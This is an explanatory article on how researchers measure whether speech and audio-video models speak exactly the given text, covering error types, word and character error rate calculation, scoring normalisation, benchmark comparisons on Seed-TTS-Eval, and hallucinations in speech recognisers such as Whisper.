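# Measuring whether speech and video models say exactly the text they were given

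## The task of speaking a given text, and the ways it fails

Text-to-speech (TTS) systems convert written text into spoken audio. Screen readers, navigation devices, telephone menus and some audiobooks use them, and related models now produce voices for dubbed films and for video generated from a written prompt. For decades researchers worked mainly on making the speech sound human. The newest systems often do sound human, but they sometimes drop, repeat or replace words, or add words that are not in the text, which older systems rarely did.

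Verbatim fidelity is the degree to which generated speech contains exactly the words of the supplied text, in order, with nothing added. The reference text is the supplied text that the output is checked against.

Verbatim fidelity is only one part of what makes speech good. The speech scientist Simon King (2025) notes in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* that researchers mostly ask listeners to judge how natural a clip sounds and how closely it resembles the target speaker. Neither judgement measures whether the words are right. For nearly a decade from 2008, the most natural-sounding entries in the Blizzard Challenge, a yearly comparison of TTS systems, came from a different kind of system than the most intelligible ones. A close voice match doesn't guarantee intelligible speech either. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026) had five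 systems clone voices from recorded meetings, and F5-TTS had the highest composite score for voice similarity (64.7 out of 100) but the lowest for intelligibility (19.5).

Intelligibility is the concept closest to fidelity, and researchers often measure both with the same number, but the two differ. A voice that clearly says "fifty" where the text has "fifteen" is intelligible but does not match the text. Xiang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS*, use the term "content consistency" for roughly what verbatim fidelity means here, and score it separately from speaker similarity and audio quality.

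A faithful model says exactly what it was given, even if the text is false or ungrammatical. If the text says the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, a model that says Paris has made an error. Zhang, Bartley and colleagues (2023), in *A Chat About Boring Problems*, tested language models on rewriting text into speakable words and needed a separate error category for helpful repairs, such as changing "he sleep yesterday" to "he slept yesterday".

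### What the user supplies

In plain text-to-speech, the user supplies a text and chooses a voice, either from a fixed menu or by giving a voice prompt, a short recording of the person to imitate. Baroudi and colleagues compared the two ways that Qwen3-TTS, an open model from Alibaba, accepts a voice prompt. In the default mode, the user provides the recording and its transcript, and the model continues in the same voice with the new text. In the other mode, the model receives the voice only as a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it, and needs no transcript. The default mode copies the sound of a voice more closely when the recording is clean, but its input contains both the transcript and the new text, and the model should speak only the new text.

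Dubbing adds further requirements. *CoSyncDiT* (2026) defines film dubbing as speaking a given script in a reference voice, in time with the lips of a character in silent footage. The dubbing model in *FunCineForge* (2026) takes frames of the speaker's face, the script, a written instruction, the type of scene, the start and end times and speaker details for each stretch of speech, and sample recordings of each voice. When the film also changes language, the script is a translation, which seldom lasts as long as the original line. *PS-TTS* (2026) has a language model paraphrase the translation until its spoken length fits. The original line, the translation and the paraphrase could then each be called "the text". Speech can match the paraphrase word for word and still differ from the translation an editor approved, so a fidelity score for dubbing means little unless the reader knows which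 text it was measured against.

Audio-video models generate picture and sound together, and the words to be spoken are given inside a description of a scene. Google's *Video generation in the Gemini API* lists two such products, Gemini Omni Flash (the recommended default) and Veo 3.1. A sample prompt of about 130 words in Google Cloud's *Best practices for generating videos* describes an archive in Paris, a historian's hair, coat and scarf, and the tone of her voice, and ends "Clara says: It has to be here". Only the last five words are to be spoken. Google Cloud advises users to introduce speech with a colon and leave out quotation marks, which can lead the model to show the line as text on the screen. Anyone who checks such a video must first extract the reference text from the prompt and, if there are several characters, note who should speak each line.

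### From written text to waveform

Suppose a clinic sends this reminder through a speech model: "Dr. Patel will see you on 1/4 at 9:15."

The first step is verbalisation, which turns written forms into words that can be pronounced. For an American clinic, the result is "Doctor Patel will see you on January fourth at nine fifteen". Mature commercial systems do this in a component called the front-end, partly with hand-written rules. Other systems use a second language model. *TontaubeV1* (2026) offers one optionally, with a warning that it can normalise wrongly or alter the wording, and lets users bypass it by typing the spoken form themselves. Many recent research systems have almost no front-end and leave the speech model to learn how to read written forms from its training recordings, which King regards as a step backwards.

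Next, a tokenizer splits the text into text tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes using the same tokenizer as the company's ordinary text models.

The main step comes next and converts the text into a compact description of sound. In many current systems, this description is a sequence of audio tokens, each an entry in a learned catalogue of short sounds. Xiang and colleagues' system uses 12.5 tokens per second from a catalogue of 59,049. If the reminder takes four seconds to say, the model has to choose 50 tokens, each covering 80 milliseconds. Other systems instead predict a mel spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has in each frequency band over time. Xiang and colleagues' system does both. A language model predicts the tokens, and a second network uses that model's internal states to produce the spectrogram.

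Last, a component called a vocoder (or the decoder half of an audio codec) turns the description into a waveform, the sequence of numbers that drives a loudspeaker. At the common rate of 24,000 samples per second, four seconds of speech is 96,000 numbers. Current models find it very hard to predict sequences that long directly, so they predict tokens or spectrograms first.

Wrong words mostly come from the early steps. According to King, front-end mistakes tend to be local and to produce an incorrect word, whereas vocoder faults usually affect the whole recording. The training method of Xiang and colleagues is consistent with this. They reward the language model for correct content by running speech recognition on its audio tokens, before any spectrogram or waveform exists, which would be useless unless the tokens already encoded the words.

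### Piece by piece, or the whole utterance at once

An autoregressive model generates audio one token at a time, adding each token to its input before predicting the next. The basic design doesn't fix how long the sentence should last, so the model must also predict when to stop. King names this as a common source of error, with speech ending before the text does or speech-like sounds continuing after it. Amazon Science's *Improving quality and robustness in LLM-based text-to-speech systems* traces repetitions and cut-offs to the same lack of a planned duration. Amazon's remedy is to have the model predict the sequence of speech sounds and their durations before it generates any audio.

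The alternative is to generate the whole utterance at once, as F5-TTS does. It starts from random noise that covers the full length of the utterance and refines all of it together, over many passes, into a spectrogram. The length is set before generation begins, so the model can't run on, but it can still get the words wrong. In *Repetition, Not Length*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) gave TTS models sentences that repeat a phrase many times, a kind of text on which autoregressive models lose count. One of the two whole-utterance models they tested failed in the same way.

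Many systems are hybrids that use an autoregressive model for the order of the words and a whole-passage model for the fine detail of the sound. Most current designs of either kind choose at random among the many ways of saying a sentence, so one correct recording is weak evidence that the next will be correct. The clinic's reminder may come out right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday with no change to the text or the model.

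### One text, several correct readings

Verbatim fidelity requires "exactly the words of the supplied text", which is clear enough for ordinary prose but harder to apply to figures and abbreviations. "2024" is read as "twenty twenty-four" or "two thousand and twenty-four" when it is a year, and perhaps as "two oh two four" on a hotel door. "Dr." is read as "Doctor" before a name and "Drive" after a street. "1/2" could be one half, January second, the first of February, or page one of two.

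Sometimes the context determines the right reading. The clinic's "1/4" is January fourth in Chicago and the first of April in London, and a model that picks the wrong one gives the patient a date about three months off. Often, though, several readings are equally good. Zhang and colleagues give the telephone number 312-236-2012, which an American might read digit by digit or as "three twelve, two thirty six, twenty twelve". They also distinguish readings that are merely odd from ones they call unrecoverable. A birth date read as a string of digits sounds strange, but a listener can still work out the date. If "556" is read as "three hundred and fifty six", a listener can't recover the original number.

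A checker who accepts only one reading of a text will count many correct readings as errors. In the same study, an automatic comparison marked 540 outputs of GPT-4 as wrong, even after allowing for simple variants such as "August fourth" and "fourth of August". People checked the 540 by hand and found 108 real errors. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the fivefold overcount came from the scoring method.

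Frontier language models can now handle at least the number names. In *Last Words*, Li and Sproat (2026) invented six number systems, showed Claude Opus 4.8 a few dozen examples from each, and had it read 500 unseen numbers. Its only apparent mistakes came from bugs in their setup. It is unclear whether a speech model with one or two billion parameters can do as well. For testing, the safest course is to write the reference text out in words or to list every acceptable reading, though writing it out leaves the model's own verbalisation untested.

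### Kinds of error

The invented examples below are all based on the clinic's reminder, which should be read as "Doctor Patel will see you on January fourth at nine fifteen."

| Error | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | One word replaces another | "… at nine fifty" |
| Deletion | Words go missing | "Doctor Patel will see you at nine fifteen" |
| Insertion | Extra words appear | "Doctor Patel will not see you on January fourth …" |
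| Repetition | A word or phrase comes out again | "… on January fourth, on January fourth, at nine fifteen" |
| Truncation | The speech stops early | "Doctor Patel will see you on January" |
| Mispronunciation | The right word has the wrong sounds | "Patel" comes out almost as "petal" |
| Leaked words from the voice prompt | Words from the prompt's transcript enter the output | The prompt's speaker talks about a harbour, and the output begins "Harbour. Doctor Patel will see you …" |
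| Wrong speaker | The right words come from the wrong person | In a video, the patient speaks the receptionist's line |

Word error rate, the usual score, adds up substitutions, deletions and insertions. It counts a repetition or a leak as insertions and a truncation as deletions. A mispronounced name or a line spoken by the wrong character may not show up in a transcript. Lines given to the wrong character are a recognised problem in generated video, and *MTAVG-Bench* (2026), a test of scenes with several talkers, has separate categories for these and for confused turns.

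Baroudi and colleagues produced the leak on purpose. They changed one word in the middle of the voice prompt's transcript, left the recording alone, and had Qwen3-TTS speak a different text. The planted word was audible in 7.0% of the outputs, and in 57% of those it was the first word spoken.

Research groups differ in the terms they use for the larger failures. Baroudi and colleagues count repeated, skipped and invented words as hallucinated content. *Taming Long-form Text-to-Speech* (2026) uses "skip" only for ten or more consecutive missing words and "hallucination" only for an unbroken run of at least twenty substituted or inserted words. A missing fifteen-word sentence is therefore a hallucination for Baroudi and colleagues but a skip in the 2026 paper, and a single misplaced "not" is too short for either of that paper's categories. Amazon Science measures errors by duration and reports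 less than one second of "critical errors" per hour of long-form speech. That is a low figure, but one second is long enough for two or three words, including a date such as "January fourth".

### The recogniser as checker

Finding such errors requires a transcript of the audio. Listeners used to write these transcripts, but they are slow and expensive, and over the past decade researchers have largely replaced them with automatic speech recognition (ASR) models, or recognisers, which turn audio into text. According to King, a public challenge for synthetic speech first used a recogniser in place of listeners in 2018. Xiang and colleagues use OpenAI's Whisper for English and Paraformer for Chinese. The procedure is a round-trip test, in which researchers generate speech from a text, transcribe it, and compare the transcript with the original text.

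A typical recogniser reverses the speech model's steps. It converts the waveform into a spectrogram, one neural network condenses the spectrogram into an internal representation, and another writes out text from it. In Whisper, the second network writes one token at a time, choosing each based on the sound and the text so far. This helps it guess words in unclear recordings, but it also means it can transcribe a mispronounced word as the intended one. Modern recognisers cope so well with accents and mispronunciations that King expects them to overstate how intelligible synthetic speech is to people. For example, a speech model might say "Doctor Petal" and confuse a patient, while the recogniser writes "Dr. Patel" and no error is recorded.

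Recognisers also add differences of their own. They tend to write numbers as figures, so a correctly spoken "nine fifteen" can come back as "9:15" and fail to match a reference text in words. *Complex-Text Robustness Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis for Low-Resource Multilingual Text-to-Speech* (2026) lists this among the causes of high error scores, along with real faults such as a number dropped from a Vietnamese sentence. It also reports a transcript that repeats the Swahili phrase "kwa hivyo" ("therefore") many times, giving a character error rate of 634%. The transcript alone doesn't show whether the speech model or the recogniser produced such a loop.

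## Word error rate and the round-trip test

Word error rate (WER) turns the differences between the reference and the transcript in a round-trip test into a single number:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words in the reference.

Suppose the reference is "please send the signed form by friday" and the transcript is "please send signed form by by monday". Both have seven words, so the obvious approach is to compare the first word with the first, the second with the second, and so on. But with "the" missing, "signed" and "form" each sit one place too early, and this method marks them wrong although the voice said them correctly. It finds four errors. The standard method looks for the smallest number of single-word edits that turn the reference into the transcript, a quantity known as the Levenshtein distance.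 Here three are enough:

| Reference | please | send | the | signed | form | by | – | friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | please | send | – | signed | form | by | by | monday |
| Edit | | | deletion | | | | insertion | substitution |

The WER is 3/7, or 42.9%.

A program finds this minimum by solving shorter versions of the problem first. Let d(i, j) be the fewest edits that turn the first i words of the reference into the first j words of the transcript. Then

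d(i, j) = min[ d(i−1, j) + 1, d(i, j−1) + 1, d(i−1, j−1) + c ]

The three options are to delete a reference word, insert a transcript word, or pair the two words, where c is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. The program starts from d(0, 0) = 0 and fills in a grid. In the last cell of this example's grid, d(7, 7), the three options give totals of 4, 3 and 3, so the answer is 3. Two alignments give this total: one pairs "friday" with "monday", as in the table, and the other pairs "friday" with the second "by" and counts "monday" as an insertion.

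The total number of errors is therefore well defined, but *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition* (2025) points out that the split into substitutions, deletions and insertions can vary. If "nine fifteen" comes back as "fifteen nine", that is either two substitutions or one deletion and one insertion. A claim that one speech model "deletes more words" than another depends partly on how the scoring program breaks such ties.

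Word error rate (WER) weights every edit equally. In a seven-word sentence, losing "the" and turning "Friday" into "Monday" each add one seventh to the score, though only the second gives the wrong day. *Qualitative Evaluation of Language Model Rescoring in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) gives the example of the name "Patrick", where replacing it with "Patricia" raises WER as much as replacing it with "playing".

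WER can exceed 100%, because N counts only the reference words and insertions are unlimited. If the text is "press one" and the model says "press one, press one, press one", the four extra words over two reference words give 200%. So 100% minus WER is not an accuracy, and a single looping transcript, like the Swahili one with a character error rate of 634%, can move the average of a whole test. Some researchers remove such cases before scoring. *Accent Vector* (2026) uses two signs to filter out odd samples, a transcript with more than six words per second of audio and a reference text of fewer than two words. The first sign is a sensible way to catch loops that come from the recogniser, because a speech model that really repeats itself also makes the recording longer, so its words per second stay normal. Still, the filter changes the score, and readers can only allow for that if they know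 it was used.

### Characters and whole clips

Chinese, Japanese and Thai don't put spaces between words, so there is no obvious word count N. Researchers instead use character error rate (CER), which is the same formula with characters in place of words. *CVSS-X* (2026), a corpus of synthesised translations, reports CER for those three languages. *Training a Compact, Strong, and Realistic Text-to-Speech Model* (2026), which introduces Audio8-TTS, uses CER only for Chinese, Japanese and Korean on one of its test suites, but adds Cantonese, Arabic, Greek, Hindi, Thai and Vietnamese on another. A row of scores for many languages may therefore mix WER and CER.

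In languages with an alphabet, CER is usually lower than WER because a wrong word often shares letters with the right one, as "monday" does with "friday". The example above needs eight character edits over 31 letters (ignoring spaces), so its CER is 25.8%, compared with a WER of 42.9%.

Character error rate (CER) gives less weight to differences that are only a matter of spelling. In *Building and Evaluating a Synthetic Bengali Speech Resource for Telecom Customer Care* (2026), synthetic Bengali speech had an average WER of 2.54% and an average CER of 0.59%, with a median of zero for both. A manual check of some mismatches found variant number words, different spacing in abbreviations and alternative spellings, but no clear fault in the speech. However, CER also gives little weight to real errors such as "fifty" in place of "fifteen", a difference of only three character edits.

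Neither rate supports comparisons between languages. *What's Wrong with TTS Evaluation*, by the pseudonymous altsoph, who heads evaluation at the speech company Inworld AI, uses English and Turkish as the example. Turkish puts into one word what English says in several ("evlerimizden" is "from our houses"), so one wrong ending makes a whole word wrong in Turkish and perhaps a third of the phrase wrong in English. In French, many verb endings are silent, so a recogniser can misspell a word that the voice pronounced perfectly. Xiang and colleagues list Qwen3-TTS at 3.67% for English and 9.05% for French in a multilingual comparison, but the two numbers don't show how much worse its French is.

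Another option is to score whole clips by the exact-match rate, the share of clips whose transcript agrees with the reference in every word. *EAF-TTS* (Li, Jie and colleagues, 2026) reports it alongside WER for 399 clips of a single speaker from LJSpeech, a standard collection of read English. The original human recordings had a WER of only 2.885%, but 100 of the 399 clips contained at least one mismatch, giving an exact-match rate of 74.94%. One version of the paper's speech model had a WER of 3.162% and an exact-match rate of 71.93%, with mismatches in 112 clips.

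The two figures are compatible because a sentence has many words, any of which can be wrong. If each word had an independent 2% chance of error, a 20-word sentence would be free of errors only about two-thirds of the time. Exact match is the score closest to the definition of verbatim fidelity, since a single added "not" fails a clip. But a single variant spelling also fails it, and a clip with one wrong article counts the same as a clip of babble. Li and colleagues also report the 90th percentile of the clips' error rates to show how bad the failures are. When two versions of their model worked from raw text, each had a WER of about 5.2% over all words, but a tenth of the clips had error rates of 17% or more.

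### Scoring normalisation

In scoring normalisation, a program rewrites both texts into a common form before counting errors, so that "Friday," and "friday" match. Some version of this is unavoidable, but a rule can create errors the voice didn't make or hide errors it did. The invented examples below all use one rule, which converts everything to lower case, deletes punctuation and currency signs, and leaves numbers unchanged.

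| Text given to the model | What the voice says | Transcript | After the rule | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fee is four dollars and ninety nine cents | Exactly that | The fee is $4.99 | "the fee is four dollars and ninety nine cents" against "the fee is 499" | 6/9 = 66.7% |
| The fee is $4.99 | The fee is four hundred and ninety nine dollars | The fee is $499 | "the fee is 499" on both sides | 0% |
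| The fee is $25 | The fee is twenty five pounds | The fee is £25 | "the fee is 25" on both sides | 0% |

The first voice reads the text correctly but gets a very poor score. The second says a price a hundred times too high and the third says the wrong currency, yet both get perfect scores.

A better rule turns number words into figures in both texts and keeps decimal points and currency signs. *Accent Vector* uses Whisper's normaliser for English and the WeTextProcessing package for Mandarin. This kind of rule can handle all three prices, but it discards how the voice read the number. If the voice reads the year 1984 as "one thousand nine hundred eighty-four" and the normaliser converts that to "1984", the word error rate won't include the error.

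Rules written for transcription also tend to be too lenient here. Normalisers often delete fillers such as "um", which a transcript of a phone call may not need, so an "um" that a speech model adds to the text goes unrecorded. *mu-bench* (2026), a benchmark for recognisers, treats it as a flaw that even perfect normalisation leaves "hi" and "hey" as an error, and uses a language model to judge whether the meaning is preserved. That is reasonable for a transcript, but a test of verbatim fidelity should count "hey" in place of "hi" as an error.

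### Pooling words or averaging clips

Researchers calculate WER for a test set of many clips in two ways. They can pool the clips, dividing the total number of errors by the total number of reference words. *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition* defines the standard WER for a dataset this way. They can also calculate a WER for each clip and take the mean.

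If a 2-word clip has one error and an 18-word clip has none, the pooled WER is one error in 20 words, or 5%, while the mean over clips is (50% + 0%) / 2, or 25%. If instead the short clip is correct but the model stops halfway through the long one and loses nine words, the pooled WER is 9/20, or 45%, and the mean over clips is still 25%. Averaging over clips exaggerates small errors in short prompts, while pooling gives more weight to large failures in long passages.

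In published results, the mean over clips tends to be higher than the pooled figure. *Seeds Before Objectives* (2026), a study of recognisers for Garhwali, an Indian language, found it about two percentage points higher, because a single error in a short utterance raises the mean so much. The gap was smaller for Li and colleagues' speech model, which scored 3.162% pooled and 3.498% as a mean. According to altsoph, recognisers also make more mistakes on short clips because they have less context, which may raise the error rates of those clips further.

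Few papers are as explicit as *EAF-TTS*, which reports both a pooled WER and a mean over clips. *Motion-Omni* (Ma, Tao and colleagues, 2026), which presents a model that generates speech and body movement together, reports a "corpus-level", or pooled, WER of 2.62%. *TontaubeV1* reports a mean over clips of 1.66%. Both use the same 1,088 English texts and the same recogniser, but the two scores are slightly different quantities. The model card for *FireRedTTS3* gives an average "WER/CER" of 3.04% on the same benchmark. This average mixes errors per English word with errors per Chinese character, so it is neither a word error rate nor a character error rate.

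### Seed-TTS-Eval and its scores

Seed-TTS-Eval is a benchmark that researchers at ByteDance released in 2024 with their Seed-TTS model. Most recent papers on voice cloning report a score on it. Each item consists of a voice prompt, its transcript, and a new text for the model to speak in the same voice. According to the *Seed-TTS-Eval* page in the documentation for EvalScope, a testing toolkit, the English items come from Common Voice, a collection of recordings of volunteers reading sentences aloud, and the Chinese items come from the DiDiSpeech-2 corpus.

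*EmphTTS* (2026) and Ma and colleagues count 1,088 English items in the test set, while Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence*, count 1,000. *TontaubeV1* notes that the original scores for Seed-TTS and for human recordings are for a 1,000-clip version. Whisper-large-v3 transcribes the English speech. Paraformer transcribes the Chinese speech and a "hard" subset of complex sentences, both of which are scored by CER instead of WER (*SemaVoice*, 2026). The usual scoring script converts the English to lower case and strips all punctuation except apostrophes.

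The best English scores are now between 1.2% and 1.6%. The table adds *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) and *CosyVoice 3* (2025) to the papers above.

| System | English WER | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS (1.7 billion parameters) | 1.24% | *Training a Compact, Strong, and Realistic Text-to-Speech Model* |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 1.26% | *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* |
| Dots.TTS | 1.30% | Xiang and colleagues |
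| CosyVoice 3 | 1.45% | *CosyVoice 3* |
| Audio8-TTS | 1.46% | *Training a Compact, Strong, and Realistic Text-to-Speech Model* |
| Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS | 1.54% | Xiang and colleagues |
| TontaubeV1 | 1.66% (mean over clips) | *TontaubeV1* |
| Audex (fixed voice) | 1.70% | Kong and colleagues |
| F5-TTS | 1.83% | Xiang and colleagues |
| Human recordings | 2.14% | *CosyVoice 3* |
| Seed-TTS | 2.25% | Xiang and colleagues |
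| Motion-Omni | 2.62% (pooled) | Ma and colleagues |

The order of the rows is less reliable than it looks, because researchers seldom run all the systems in such a list themselves. *DiTAR* (2025) takes every rival's score from that rival's own paper, and *SemaVoice* combines its own runs with published numbers. The same system can therefore have different scores in different lists. For example, F5-TTS has 1.83% in most lists and 2.04% in the one by Ma and colleagues.

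The task varies as well. Kong and colleagues tested one training stage of their model in two ways. It scored 2.07% when it had to imitate a voice prompt and 1.76% when it spoke in a single built-in voice. The difference of about 0.3 points is as large as the gap between the first and the sixth row of the table, and it comes from the same model speaking the same texts. (The 1.70% in the table is for the finished model, which has only the built-in voice.)

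Small gaps also correspond to very few words. At roughly ten words per clip, the English set has about 11,000 words, so the 0.06-point gap between the first and third rows is six or seven words, too few to rank the systems. altsoph argues that below about 1.5%, the recogniser's noise becomes part of the result. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, add that once WER is low enough, listeners hardly perceive further reductions. Gains of hundredths of a percentage point are therefore not worth pursuing for how the speech sounds, but they may still matter for fidelity, because a listener who doesn't have the text can't tell that a fluently spoken date is wrong.

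Results on other test sets are also hard to compare. Yang and colleagues found that researchers use different parts of LibriSpeech test-clean, a popular set of audiobook recordings. One well-known system was tested on 1,234 utterances, another on 1,127 with punctuation and capitals restored, and two more on subsets of only 40. Most studies also didn't publish their list of voice prompts.

### Why a score below the human one is not better reading

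Nine systems in the table have a lower WER than the human recordings, but this doesn't show that they read more accurately than people, because the human score depends on which recordings are used. *SynTTS-Commands* (2025) draws roughly that conclusion when it describes the WER and voice similarity of CosyVoice 2 on LibriSpeech as "closely matching or surpassing human performance". On Seed-TTS-Eval, the same model scores 2.57%, which is worse than the human recordings there.

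The human score varies even on a single benchmark. *DiTAR* gives it as 2.06% on the English set instead of 2.14%. If both figures are drawn from the same recordings, the difference must come from the selection of clips or the scoring, not from the volunteers' reading.

WER counts every disagreement between a text and a transcript, whether the speaker misread a word, the recogniser misheard it, or normalisation failed to remove a difference in spelling. The Common Voice volunteers have varied accents, microphones and rooms, which make the recogniser more likely to mishear them. Synthetic speech is often cleaner and closer to a standard pronunciation. A model can therefore get a lower WER than the volunteers because its speech is easier to transcribe, even if it misreads just as many words.

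The WER can change even when the reading stays the same. Li and colleagues passed their 399 human recordings through an audio codec, which compresses a recording and rebuilds it, and transcribed the results. The rebuilt recordings scored very slightly better than the originals, with the WER falling from 2.885% to 2.856% and the number of exactly matching clips rising from 299 to 301.

To take invented figures, if the volunteers misread 0.2% of the words and the recogniser wrongly transcribes another 1.94%, their measured error rate is 2.14%. If the model misreads 0.8% and the recogniser wrongly transcribes another 0.44%, its measured rate is 1.24%. The model would then score better despite making four times as many reading errors. The published numbers would fit equally well if the model did read better than the volunteers. To find out, someone would have to listen to both sets of recordings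 while following the text and mark the words each reader got wrong.

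## Speech that transcription models invent

Recognisers sometimes write phrases or whole sentences that nobody spoke. A round-trip test counts those words as the speech model's errors. *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition* (Frieske and Shi, 2024) defines a hallucination as a transcript that is fluent and coherent but unrelated in meaning to the audio. Adding "thanks for watching" to the transcript of a clinic's reminder is a hallucination, whereas writing "fifty" for "fifteen" is an ordinary error because the two words sound alike.

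### "Careless Whisper"

The best-known evidence comes from *Careless Whisper*, by Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024). They used interviews from AphasiaBank, a research archive of speech from people with aphasia (a language disorder caused by brain injury, often a stroke) and a control group without it. They cut nearly 40 hours of English speech from 437 people into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each, 5,335 from speakers with aphasia and 7,805 from the control group. They ran each segment through OpenAI's Whisper service twice, in April and May 2023.

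The method relied on invented text changing from run to run. A program picked out segments where the April and May transcripts differed by several words and were both longer than the human transcript, and the researchers then checked these by hand. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The April transcript added an instruction to combine softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the May transcript added one to dip two or three sticks in egg wash.

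The check confirmed hallucinations in 187 segments, or 1.4%. The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the control group. Some segments failed in only one of the two runs, so 312 of about 26,000 transcripts contained invented text, which is closer to the "roughly 1%" usually quoted. Koenecke and colleagues found explicit harms in 38% of the 312. Violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes appeared in 19%, and made-up names, relationships or illnesses in 13%. Another 8% contained the language of video presenters or websites, such as "Thank you for watching!" at the end of a transcript of someone retelling Cinderella. Some transcripts fell into more than one of these categories.

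These counts are probably too low because the method misses any invented text that is identical in both runs. Stock phrases like that one seem the most likely to be missed this way.

The researchers also examined how services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI transcribed the 187 segments. They found no comparable inventions and concluded that the problem was, at the time, specific to OpenAI. But they had selected those segments because Whisper failed on them, so they would have missed a service that invented text only in other segments. After an update in late 2023, Whisper still hallucinated on only 12 of the 187 segments.

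### Later audits and newer recognisers

Much of the same team ran a fairer comparison in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, by Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026). This time all six services transcribed all 6,185 segments, again from AphasiaBank. The researchers used several text measures to pick out 1,198 suspicious files and reviewed them by hand. They confirmed 56 hallucinations from Whisper, a rate of at least 0.9%, and found none from the other five services. Of the 56, 53 were for speakers with aphasia, and 35 contained invented text in a language other than English. The transcripts date from October 2023, and Google has since twice replaced the model they tested, so the result is weak evidence about today's services.

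Openly available recognisers from companies other than OpenAI also invent speech. For *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) ran seven recognisers on recorded earnings calls: four versions of OpenAI's Whisper, two of NVIDIA's Canary, and NVIDIA's Parakeet. They picked clips on which the seven disagreed most and paid annotators to mark any text that matched no sound in the recording. All seven hallucinated, in 21.4% to 43.8% of the 3,611 clips. Parakeet did so in 33.7% of clips, compared with 23.8% for Whisper large-v3. Because the researchers chose hard clips, these rates don't represent everyday use.

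Recognisers built around large language models also invent speech. In *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps*, Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 1.1% for both Qwen2-Audio and Voxtral-3B on English speeches from the European Parliament. On recorded telephone calls, the rate was 20.6% for Qwen2-Audio and 15.8% for Voxtral. They labelled most transcripts with a formula based partly on WER. On a hand-labelled sample of the parliamentary speeches, the formula was nearly always right when it flagged a transcript, but it missed more than half of the hallucinations. They did not check the formula this way on the telephone calls.

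The newest models can also fail in ways that Whisper's critics didn't look for. In *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR*, Kuang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested four of them, including Qwen3-ASR, on mixed Chinese and English speech and on spoken instructions. The models translated phrases, repeated themselves, dropped most of the speech, or obeyed a spoken "please translate" instead of transcribing it. This was a stress test, so it doesn't show how common these errors are, but it is relevant here because about half of the material was synthetic speech. If test texts contain instructions, some correct clips will probably be transcribed wrongly.

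Whisper large-v3 still matters most here because it is used to score the English half of Seed-TTS-Eval. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, tested it on audio without speech, for which the correct transcript is empty. It produced words for 61.9% of 42 clips of room tone and 97.0% of 600 music clips, and every clip's transcript contained at least a punctuation mark. *AURA* (2026) reports 89% or 98% for city noises, depending on whether the transcripts are normalised before counting. An earlier and much larger test, *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, by Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), found words in 40.3% of 301,317 transcripts. An average of these figures would be meaningless because the audio and the counting rules differ too much.

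### How silence becomes words

Whisper processes audio in 30-second windows and pads anything shorter. An encoder network processes the sound, and a decoder network writes the text. Before writing each token, the decoder assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary.

When speech is clear, the audio determines nearly every word the decoder writes. During a pause or a stretch of noise, the audio doesn't favour any word, so the decoder relies on which words usually follow which. To write nothing, it has to select a stop marker, and Zolkepli describes stopping as the thing the decoder does worst. Recognisers trained on Whisper's transcripts may also have little training in writing nothing, because their training clips are usually cut around speech and the correct transcript is almost never empty.

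Each word then influences the next. "Thanks" makes "for" likely, and "thanks for" makes "watching" likely. A phrase can also make its own repetition more likely, which produces loops.

Invented text often repeats the same few phrases. In the 2025 experiments, "thank you" made up 24.8% of the invented transcripts and "thanks for watching" another 10.3%. Credits to subtitlers also appeared. Barański and colleagues attribute these phrases to the video transcripts in Whisper's training data. The particular noise seems to have little effect on the text, since the same recording often produced different text when they cut it to a different length.

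According to *Beyond Transcription* (2025), a simple classifier can tell speech from non-speech using the decoder's internal states, even though the decoder writes confident text for both. The decoder therefore contains the information that nobody is speaking but produces a transcript anyway. Waldendorf and colleagues examined attention, the weights that determine which parts of the input a model draws on for each word. They found that attention moves forward through the recording in a correct transcript but tends to return to the beginning in a hallucination. *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) traces hallucinations mainly to attention that relies too heavily on text.

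Besides this kind of decoder, the encoder may also be a weak point. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied two recognisers of other designs and found that skipping the encoder's last block changed nearly every transcript, while skipping middle blocks changed little. They consider a failure at this last stage necessary for hallucination but not its full cause.

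Pauses are probably also only part of the explanation. In *Careless Whisper*, 41% of the audio from speakers with aphasia contained no voice, compared with 15% for the control group, and a larger share of silence predicted hallucinations. But the difference within each group was small. In the aphasia group, segments that led to hallucinations were 42.4% silence, and those that didn't were 40.6%. Mei and colleagues edited 241 recordings in seven ways and transcribed them again. Adding ten seconds of silence at the start made no statistically significant difference, but adding loud noise throughout the recording or cutting it off mid-sentence did.

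### Rates under distribution shift

Distribution shift occurs when a recogniser transcribes audio unlike the audio it was trained on. Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, tested 20 recognisers on such audio, from court hearings to air traffic control, using 1,000 random clips from each collection. They also altered recordings with white noise, changes of pitch and speed, and adversarial noise, which is designed to make a recogniser fail.

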